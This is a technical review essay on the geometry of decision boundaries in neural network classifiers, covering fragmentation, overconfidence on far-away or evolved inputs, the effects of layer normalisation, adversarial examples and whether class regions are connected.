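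Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, reported that complicated boundaries appear late in training and then vanish. He trained VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and studied cats and dogs, the two classes it confused most. In the 512-dimensional activity of the last hidden layer, he found the two directions along which the cat and dog images varied most, and used them as the axes of a map. For each point on the map, he averaged the full activity of the nearest training images and passed the average to the output layer. When training accuracy was between 99% and 100%, the map had blurry, irregular areas where cats and dogs overlapped. Once accuracy reached 100%, the boundary was almost a straight line.

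Yao's map differs from the planes between images because it compresses the 512 dimensions of the last hidden layer into two. The output layer computes each logit as a linear function of that layer, so the boundary between cat and dog in the full 512 dimensions is flat throughout training. The irregular areas on the map come from compressing this space while the two classes still overlap in it. The overlap between the training images of cats and dogs disappears during training, which shows that the hidden layers learn to separate the classes. But a network could separate its training images perfectly and still give erratic labels to blends of them.

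Yao also found that the boundaries just before the end of training were more informative than the final ones. In the final network, cats and dogs were as easy to separate with a straight line as other pairs, yet the network still confused them more often on test images. This weakness was visible in the overlap between cats and dogs late in training, but not in the final map.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) provide the more direct evidence in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, because they counted regions on planes between images during training. They trained convolutional networks with widths of 4, 10 and 64, using either correct labels or labels that were 10% wrong. Fragmentation was very low before training. After the first pass through the data, it tended to rise and fall with the error on held-out images.

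The same basic design can therefore produce a few large regions or many small ones, depending on the network's width, the errors in its training labels and how long it has trained. Because instability between examples varies in this way, a fragmented map from one network is not enough to show that neural networks in general lack structured representations. A network with random weights can also have a smooth map, so smoothness does not prove that a network's representations are good.

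### Whether fragmentation predicts generalisation

A fragmented map might still be informative about the network that produced it. Mouton and colleagues first confirmed that fragmentation peaks near the interpolation threshold, then tested fragmentation as a measure on a public benchmark of trained convolutional networks. The benchmark has eight tasks, each with networks from one architecture family trained on one dataset. Using only the training data, a measure has to rank the networks in each task by their generalisation gap, the difference between their performance on training and test data.

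The answer to their title's question was a qualified yes. On the four tasks reserved for final testing, fragmentation had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the generalisation gap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But its score on the benchmark's own measure was 17.0, lower than the 22.9, 24.2 and 27.3 of three leading existing methods. On one development task the correlation was −0.23, so networks with more regions tended to have smaller gaps.

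Measuring area worked better than counting regions. Each plane passed through three images of the same class, and they calculated how much of it received any other label. This measure scored 25.9 on the benchmark, second only to the measure that scored 27.3, and its average rank correlation was 0.66. Counting regions may do worse because a tiny speck of the wrong class counts as much as a large patch.

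They also drew planes through the hidden-layer activity of three images and passed points on those planes through the rest of the network. Fragmentation again peaked near the threshold but decreased from layer to layer. Some decrease is expected because fewer layers remain to bend the boundary. Still, counts from the last hidden layer were much less predictive than counts from the pixel planes, with an average rank correlation of 0.24. So fragmentation in pixel space is a poor guide to how disorganised the later representations are.

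The cause of fragmentation is still unknown. Mouton and colleagues checked whether it came from unusually large weights, and found that the overall size of the weights changed smoothly with width and wasn't linked to the peak. The average weight in the first two convolutional layers did increase near the peak, but this happened whether the labels were correct or wrong, even though fragmentation was much lower with correct labels.

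### Larger and more recent models

Most of these results come from small networks and from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to measure how fragmentation changes with width and label noise in large modern image classifiers. Cheng and Spiegel ran recent experiments but note that they did not test the largest architectures.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) provide the closest recent evidence in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They tested six ImageNet classifiers on surfaces between four images with the same label. The simplest surface, a direct blend of the four images, kept that label throughout in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the network, although they could always find another surface that did. Label changes between images are therefore common in larger classifiers too. The result doesn't show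 how many regions there were, because a single small patch with another label was enough for a surface to fail.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) applied the grid method to language models in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They put 128 labelled points in the prompt, each described by two numbers, and asked for the labels of 2,500 other points. A straight line separated the two classes, but all the models they compared produced fragmented maps, including GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Larger models did not produce clearly smoother maps. Those models are now old, and reading numbers from a prompt is very different from classifying photographs.

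The maps could also change while the task stayed the same. Reordering the examples in the prompt moved the boundaries. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made its boundaries smoother, provided the training changed its earlier or middle layers. Training only the output layer helped less, which suggests that some of the irregularity came from how the model processed the numbers before it chose a label.

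## What happens far from the training data

On planes through random-pixel images, Somepalli and colleagues found the same label almost everywhere, but their maps did not show how confident the network was in that label. The output layer must always choose a class, which is enough to explain why a network might label static "bird" with 15% confidence, but not with 99%. Researchers have found both high and low confidence far from the training data, depending largely on how they chose the inputs.

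### Confident labels for meaningless images

The best-known examples of high confidence come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets higher confidence.

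One version of the search started from static and changed pixels independently. The other changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

On an MNIST classifier, both searches soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. The search that changed pixels independently reached a median of only 22%, although for 45 classes it found images with at least 99% confidence.

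Many of the patterns contained something typical of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. In many images, removing copies of a repeated element lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. But the search selected images only for confidence, so once orange and blue were enough, nothing favored adding the rest of a starfish. The images show that a few features are enough for a confident label, but the network may still encode more about starfish.

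The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate its classes. The region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond the images of that class, and it can classify an image deep inside that region with high confidence even if the image doesn't resemble any of them.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and on two later designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They also tried a simpler search. It starts with a black image, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The median confidences were:

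| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved pixels | One value at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 98.0% |
| Vision transformer | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.6% |

The simpler search typically left more than 96% of the image black. It also tested 50,000 images per class, against 2,000 for the patterns and 8,000 for the evolved pixels, so the figures in the last column are not directly comparable. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool by changing pixels.

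Adding such images to the training data as an extra class helps only in some cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that it cut the median confidence for evolved patterns on an ImageNet network from 88% to 12%, but that 15 rounds of retraining did not protect the MNIST network. Gupta and colleagues found that their simpler search still reached median confidences above 97% on all three retrained networks when they allowed it up to three times as many steps.

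Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, drastically altered photographs that a network had labelled correctly, while keeping the network's label the same. The CIFAR-10 photographs became coloured noise, yet the network still gave the original labels with almost 100% confidence. A second network with a different architecture gave the original labels to only 49% of them. A detector based on the first network's confidence flagged none of the altered images, while one based on unusual hidden-layer activity flagged all of them. The hidden layers therefore contained information about the images' strangeness that the output did not show. This information was not a reliable defence, because a search for images that would evade the hidden-layer detector also succeeded.

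### Why a ReLU network can become certain

If inputs can be arbitrarily large, you don't need to search for ones that a ReLU network classifies with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as desired.

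The proof uses the flat-sided cells into which a ReLU network divides its input space. Multiplying x by a growing α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The cells are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. There are also finitely many cells, so beyond some distance the line stays in a single cell forever. There, each logit is a linear function of α:

zₖ(αx) = α·sₖ + cₖ

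where sₖ is the slope of class k's logit along the line and cₖ is a constant. If class m has the largest slope, its confidence is

1 / [1 + Σ exp(−α(sₘ − sₖ) − (cₘ − cₖ))]

where the sum covers all the other classes. Every sₘ − sₖ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence tends to 1. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a related result about training. ReLU networks with far more weights than they need, trained by gradient descent, approach linear functions along any line from the origin.

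For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and two classes, A and B, and the logit for A minus the logit for B is 2·max(0, x) − 1. The confidence in A is then 1/(1 + exp(−difference)). At x = 1, the difference is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At x = 5, the difference is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. Even if the training data contained nothing beyond x = 1, confidence would keep rising there because the difference keeps growing at the same rate.

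For negative x, the ReLU gives zero, so the difference stays at −1 and the confidence in B stays at 73% at any distance. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no two classes' logits have the same slope in any cell. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random static by increasing factors until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then made the images valid by lowering every value above the maximum to the maximum, and more than 98% of the images still got over 95% confidence. With a factor of 28, though, this step leaves about 96% of the values at full brightness, so the image is nearly white.

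### Reversion to a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found almost the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards the best answer a network could give without using its input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes.

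They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar versions of the data. These included noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, skin lesions from other countries and Amazon reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar the new data were, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training data. Its score was 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. For ordinary classifiers, they measured the distance between the output and the constant guess as

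Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ is the network's confidence in class j and qⱼ is that class's frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the distance is 0 if the network gives each class 10%, and about 2.3 if it is certain of one.

Distances tended to fall as inputs became less familiar, for convolutional networks and a text transformer, and for three loss functions. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only misclassified reviews from the new users, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data.

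The effect comes from the hidden layers, whose weights are adjusted during training to respond to patterns in the training images. Unfamiliar images match these patterns less well, so the weighted signal is weaker, and it weakens further in later layers. The constants that each layer adds, called biases, then largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they also replaced the signal at a late layer with zero, and the biases alone produced nearly the constant guess.

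Suppose three quarters of the training photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. A bias that puts the cat logit 1.1 above the dog logit gives "cat" a 75% probability on its own. If the features in a clear photograph of a cat add 5 to that difference, the probability rises to 99.8%. If an aeroplane activates the same features weakly and adds only 0.2 to the bias, the probability is 79%.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) describe deep networks as filters that remove whatever does not help with the training task. They note that confidence alone separates familiar from unfamiliar images with scores of 0.75 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The failures in their experiments came less from extrapolation than from overlap, meaning that unfamiliar images produced much the same activity in the last hidden layer as training images. Such failures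 reveal more about the network's representations than confident labels on enormous inputs do. But the overlap may only reflect the training task, as it did for the cats and dogs that Li and colleagues tested.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial examples for an MNIST network produced stronger hidden-layer signals than ordinary digits did, and outputs farther from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages reverted to its constant guess when the faces were blurred, but speckled noise raised its estimates instead. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

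The constant guess depends on the training objective, so a designer can choose a more useful one. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that, unlike an ordinary classifier, could decline to answer. The network predicted the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The constant guess for these rewards is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As images became noisier, the network's predictions moved towards these values, and declining more often had the highest predicted reward.

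### Limiting the output with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a layer. It subtracts the average μ of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation σ:

new zⱼ = (zⱼ − μ) / σ

Doubling every value in a layer does not change the result of layer normalization. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's expected output within a fixed limit for every input.

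The proof uses K, the gradient similarity in the formula that Domingos derived. In an infinitely wide network, K does not change during training. After training with squared error, the average output over random initial weights is

average f(x) = Σₙ aₙ K(x, xₙ)

where the coefficients aₙ depend on the training data but not on x. Without normalisation, K can grow without limit as x gets larger, and for some training sets the output does too. With normalisation, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. Because K is an inner product of gradients, K(x, xₙ) cannot exceed C in size either, so the average output is never larger than C times the sum of the |aₙ|.

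Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in experiments. The outputs of ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units continued in roughly a straight line outside the training range, while the outputs of those with layer normalisation levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On these, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation and those without it 31%, although the two differed by at most two percentage points on small proteins. The researchers do not claim to have solved extrapolation, since the correct answer may keep growing outside the training range.

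A simplified normalisation shows the effect in the two-class example. Replacing max(0, x) with x/√(x² + 1) divides x by the length of the pair (x, 1). The result is always below 1, so the logit difference is also below 1, and the confidence in A stays below 74% however large x is. But a factor of 10 instead of 2 would raise the limit on the logit difference to 9 and the limit on the confidence to 99.99%. For large negative x, the confidence in B approaches 95% even with a factor of 2, whereas it stayed at 73% in the ReLU version.

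Even when a network's output is limited to a fixed range, it can change suddenly within that range. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that normalisation layers can make a network's sensitivity to small input changes grow exponentially with depth, even if each layer's weights are strictly limited. Their main example is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a group of examples.

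### When each behaviour occurs

According to *Exactness at Inference*, outputs far from the training data grow without limit in regression networks that have few input variables and no normalisation. They tend towards a constant when the input has many dimensions, or when normalisation or softmax limits the values.

A classifier's softmax confidences cannot exceed 1, but its logits can grow without limit, and when they do, confidence moves towards 1 rather than towards a cautious guess. Kang and colleagues found that the hidden signal weakened similarly with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither, so reversion to a cautious guess does not require normalisation.

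How a classifier behaves far from its training data depends on what "far" means, as Pearce and colleagues point out. The ReLU theorem covers inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, which eventually turns even a weak preference for one class into certainty. An unfamiliar image with ordinary pixel values activates the learned features weakly, and no such scaling amplifies the response. But a search for high confidence selects the unusual images that activate those features strongly.

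Hein and colleagues measured both effects in the same networks. They gave each network blurred static, then searched for a more confident version by changing each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. The average confidences were:

| Training set | Test images | Blurred static | Static after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
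| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Every network was less confident on static than on its test images, as reversion predicts. But confidence stayed far above that of a constant guess, which would be 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

### Changing distant outputs without better categories

An architectural change can alter a network's outputs far from the data without improving its representation of the categories. In the two-class example, the ReLU version switches from B to A at x = 0.5 and the normalised version at about x = 0.58. Their confidence differs greatly at large x, but normalisation adds no information about what distinguishes A from B.

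*Exactness at Inference* gives a similar example with networks trained to compute x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the output of a ReLU network continued in a straight line, while that of a network with S-shaped units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Its output grew in both directions but was only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. None of the networks had learned to square a number, and the choice of unit determined how each one failed.

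The output layer can have a similar effect in a classifier. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights fixed in different arrangements. All the networks were around 99.5% accurate, but they differed widely in how well their confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing. Layer normalisation also does not protect against a search among valid images. The vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues tested uses it in every block, and was still the easiest to fool by changing pixels.

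Training can change distant outputs in the same limited way. Hein and colleagues repeatedly searched for static that their networks classified with high confidence, and trained the networks to give every class equal confidence on it. On static found by such a search, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 100% to 11%, while its test error hardly changed. Its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of things. The MNIST network's average confidence on handwritten characters from a set that includes letters fell only from 82% to 75%. The training made much less difference for unfamiliar images that resembled the networks' own categories than it did for static.

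## How near the decision boundary lies, and whether class regions hold together

Classifiers that fail on tiny deliberate changes often tolerate much larger random ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For a typical pair, a small deliberate change could make the network misclassify about 90% of the test images. They then added random noise, up to five times as large as the deliberate change, to each of these vulnerable images 2,000 times. Only 2.6% of the images were ever misclassified.

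High-dimensional geometry can explain this pattern without any assumption about representations, because a boundary can pass very close to every natural image even though random changes to the image rarely cross it. It isn't obvious why a muddled representation of cats would produce the same pattern.

### A close boundary that noise rarely reaches

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which can each run from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score

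score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose that a certain photograph of a cat lies at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary.

The shortest route to the boundary changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If all the weights are the same size, with some positive and some negative, each pixel has to change by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. That is 2.3 grey levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. These small changes are enough to reach the boundary because all 3,072 of them push the score in the same direction.

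With random noise, the effects of individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. A random step of length r typically moves the image only r/√3072 towards or away from the boundary. To move it 0.5, the step has to be about 27.7 long, 55 times the length of the deliberate change. The typical pixel then changes by half the full brightness range, which would obscure the photograph. Even at that length, only about one random step in six crosses the boundary.

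Sutton and colleagues prove a general limit for a flat boundary. If an image with n pixel values lies at distance ε from the boundary, and the noise comes from a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability of crossing is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For 3,072 pixel values and δ ten times as large as ε, this is less than one in ten million.

Real networks mislabel noisy images more often than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues added noise up to ten times as long as the deliberate change, and 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images got a wrong label at least once in 2,000 tries. The limit for a flat boundary is about 0.02%. One possible reason for the gap is that the attack did not find the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary was only half as far away as the deliberate change was long, the noise was 20 times the distance to the boundary, and even a flat boundary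 would produce several wrong labels in 2,000 tries. Curved boundaries may also contribute. On ImageNet photographs, which had 150,528 pixel values each, noise ten times as long as the deliberate change affected only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for a ResNet-50. The flat model explains why the two kinds of change have such different effects, but it doesn't predict the rates accurately.

The argument also requires at least a small gap between the images and the boundary. If the cat photograph were only 0.009 from the boundary, a random step of length 0.5 would cross it about one time in six. Tolerance of noise is therefore evidence of some gap, but the gap can be too small to protect against deliberate changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

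### Distances around real images

A flat boundary is a simplification. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of trained networks around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, which their networks all classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeatedly for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. They also located the boundary along 100 random combinations of these directions.

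The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one after changes of increasing length, in the nearest direction and in the tenth.

| Length of change | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, nearest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
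| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 was nearly always enough to reach the decision boundary. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this length alters each pixel by just over one grey level, half the distance in the linear example. For most images, moving along the tenth direction also reached the boundary within a length of 0.25.

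As the researchers added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually only a little farther away, but in some cases much farther. The changes became visible at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

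A linear classifier could not produce this result. Any direction at right angles to the shortest route to a flat boundary runs parallel to that boundary and never meets it, so each flat boundary supplies only one direction. With ten classes, an image has at most nine such boundaries. The 50 short directions therefore mean that the boundary bends around the image or has many pieces nearby. The result also counts against an early suggestion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

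The boundary may not be this close in every direction, since fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. The averages also leave out random combinations whose boundary lay beyond pure black or pure white, and for the ordinary network these made up as much as 60% of the samples. On MNIST, the distances were much larger, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

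### The shape of the boundary

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r, and a flat surface has a curvature of zero. Let F be the difference between the logits of two classes, so that their boundary is where F = 0. In a direction v along the boundary, with v of length one, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the table of its second derivatives. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, which makes this formula useless, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth relative of ReLU. They measured the curvature for 50 of the images, in the ten nearest directions for each.

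The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images, and more curved in the directions that the search had found than in random ones. At every point, it bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the ordinary network, it bent away on average, so the neighbouring class bulged towards the image.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar pattern around 1,000 images in two older CIFAR-10 networks (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same for different images. Random noise had 25% of its length within a set of 200 of these shared directions, as expected by chance, while adversarial changes had 60% to 64%. The networks were thus sensitive to a particular set of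 patterns, the strongest of which looked like small patches of stripes.

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial images, which have been pushed across the decision boundary, lost their wrong labels under much less random noise than the original images needed to lose their right ones. The paper defines an image's persistence as the largest amount of noise at which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its label. For AlexNet, the average persistence was 0.0155 on photographs of goldfinches and 0.0049 on adversarial versions of them. For VGG16, a later ImageNet network, the figures were 0.0146 and 0.0011.

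Part of this difference is expected, because an attack usually stops soon after it crosses the boundary. But Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to its adversarial version, and it dropped sharply at the boundary. If the boundary were flat there, persistence would be about the same just on either side of it. They conclude that adversarial examples lie in narrow, cone-like or strongly curved parts of the wrong class's region.

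This can be true even though Paiton and colleagues found adversarial examples in many connected directions. Noise moves an image in all directions, and for a CIFAR-10 image only about 13% of the noise's length lies within any given set of 50 directions. A region can extend far in those 50 directions and still be thin in most of the others, so noise soon moves the image out of it.

### Training method, architecture and accuracy

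Adversarial training moved the decision boundary much farther from the test images, as the table shows. Shifting each image by a distance of 0.5 toward the nearest part of the boundary made the ordinary network misclassify all of them, while the adversarially trained network still classified 65% correctly. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, especially close to the test images.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, WideResNet-70. With ordinary training, distances to the decision boundary were almost the same for both architectures. With adversarial training, the boundary was farther away in the larger network, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. They conclude that training method matters more than architecture. Both networks are convolutional and from the same general family, so this may not hold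 for a vision transformer. They also trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, although five runs on MNIST varied little.

Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of distance to the decision boundary. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate on unaltered photographs than the normally trained one, even though its boundary was much farther away.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found a closer link between accuracy and the boundary's area. They estimated the area within a part of the input space by sampling random points there and using a quick adversarial attack to count those within a small distance t of the boundary. Points this close form a layer whose volume is roughly 2t times the boundary's area, so a higher count means a larger area. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts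 of dropout, those with a smaller boundary area were more accurate. The relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Burfitt and colleagues compared networks with similar training, and among such networks a simpler boundary may well go with better generalisation. Adversarial training changes the objective, which moves the boundary farther from the examples but lowers accuracy somewhat.

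Adversarial training also changed which classes lay near an image. In the ResNet-50, the labels found around an image became more evenly spread over the other classes, for every class except birds and ships. The effect was weaker in WideResNet-70, where it appeared in only six of the ten classes. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker match between closeness in the input space and similarity of meaning. If so, a more distant boundary does not necessarily mean a more sensible arrangement of classes.

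### Paths within a class region

Patches of a class region that look separate on a plane between training images can join outside that plane. Each region may therefore be connected, even though the maps of such planes and the closeness of the boundary to every image seem to suggest many small fragments. To find out, Fawzi and colleagues searched for paths between images that had the same label.

They started with the straight line between two images. If the network's label changed along the way, they moved the midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then repeated the process on each half. They used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

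- two photographs that the network gave the same label
- a photograph, and a photograph of something else that they had altered to get the same label
- a photograph, and static that they had altered to get the same label

Nearly straight paths connected every pair tested. The region for "puma", for example, joined photographs that the network labelled "puma" to static that it also labelled "puma".

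The regions were not convex, since a straight line between two points in the same region could pass outside it. A random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not. The shared curved directions help to explain why straight lines between two images usually stayed inside the region. Only 9% to 10% of the length of the difference between two CIFAR-10 images lay in those directions, less than for random noise. An image can therefore be moved a long way towards another with little movement in the directions where the network is most sensitive.

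### Filling loops

A region can be connected and still have a hole. For example, a pole from floor to ceiling leaves the rest of the room connected, but a loop of string around the pole cannot shrink to a point without passing through it. The same can happen in any higher number of dimensions, so finding paths between points in a region cannot show that the region has no holes.

Swaminathan and Akgün looked for such holes by trying to fill a loop formed by four images with a surface that stays inside the class region. They started with the direct blend of the four images. Wherever a patch of the blend contained another label, they divided the patch into four and moved any new corners that fell outside the class region back into it. They stopped when every patch either had passed a check on a grid of points, or had the right label at its corners and was less than about half a grey level across.

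They filled all 6,000 loops in their ImageNet classifiers, one per class in each network. They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average logit to get varied labels. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. The other 643 reached the maximum number of subdivisions, so it is unknown whether they could be filled.

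Training may therefore make class regions hold together better. In support of this, an average of 82% of the sampled points on the starting surfaces already had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones. However, the adjustment turns the untrained network into a different classifier, so training is not the only difference. The work needed to fill a loop also did not fall steadily as training continued and accuracy rose.

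The researchers tested whether their method could detect holes by applying it to an artificial region with a known hole. The method could not fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed smaller holes and wrongly counted the loop as filled. The researchers also rechecked two of the finished ImageNet surfaces at 8,450 points and found that six points had the wrong label, all inside very small patches. The results are therefore good evidence against large holes around the tested loops, but they don't prove that the regions have no holes.

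The repairs are a more serious limit on what the experiment can show about categories. Direct blending produced points with other labels inside most of the loops, and the method filled those loops by bending the surface around these stray points. In three surfaces the researchers examined closely, each new point was within about a twentieth of a grey level of the average of the points it came from. Such tiny repairs are possible because the region with the right label is so close to the stray points, and this closeness also makes adversarial examples possible. A loop can therefore be filled even if many of the plain blends inside it get other labels.

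### What a connected region contains

The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved already showed that class regions contain images no person would place in them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of this unrecognisable material there is. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network had more than 90% confidence in a chosen class. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in, using

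(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The result is 1 if the images vary along a single line, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction.

The natural CIFAR-10 photographs in a class had a dimension of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class had a dimension of about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's region for "cat" nearly fills the input space, so any other image must lie close to it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be harder to fool, and their regions tended to lie farther from other images. In the most robust networks, samples from the few classes with the lowest dimensions looked somewhat more like the class.

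The measurement supports a weaker conclusion. Each image begins as independent static and stops changing once the confidence passes 90%. If a small change is enough, the finished images keep nearly all the variety of the original static. A score of 3,060 then shows that the "cat" region passes close to almost any static image, but not that it takes up much of the space. A thin sheet that winds through a room is close to every point in it but has little volume. All ten CIFAR-10 classes had similarly high scores, although their regions cannot each fill most of the same space.

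In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the dimension was just as high for a meaningless string of letters as for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". The measure therefore does not separate concepts the model has learned from meaningless prompts.

Even if every class region were one connected piece without holes, it would match a human category poorly because of the unrecognisable images inside it. Knowing whether a region is connected or fragmented is therefore not enough to tell how the hidden layers represent the class.

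### Why the boundary is so close

High dimension explains how a tiny change to every pixel can add up to a change of label, and why random noise rarely has the same effect, but it doesn't force the boundary to be as close as it is. Yousefzadeh's average distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is about 19 on the scale used here, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ordinary network's boundary was usually within 0.25 of an image, so in most cases it could have been much farther away.

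The adversarially trained networks show that the boundary can lie farther away with the same architecture and the same 3,072 pixel values. Bell and colleagues found something similar on MNIST. Fooling their one-layer network with the strongest penalty on large weights took changes more than twice as large as fooling most of their convolutional networks. Every network received the same 784 pixels, so input dimension cannot explain the difference. On the one-layer network, adversarial labels also persisted under more noise than the correct labels on natural images did. But this network was much less accurate, at 87% compared with about 99% for the larger convolutional networks.

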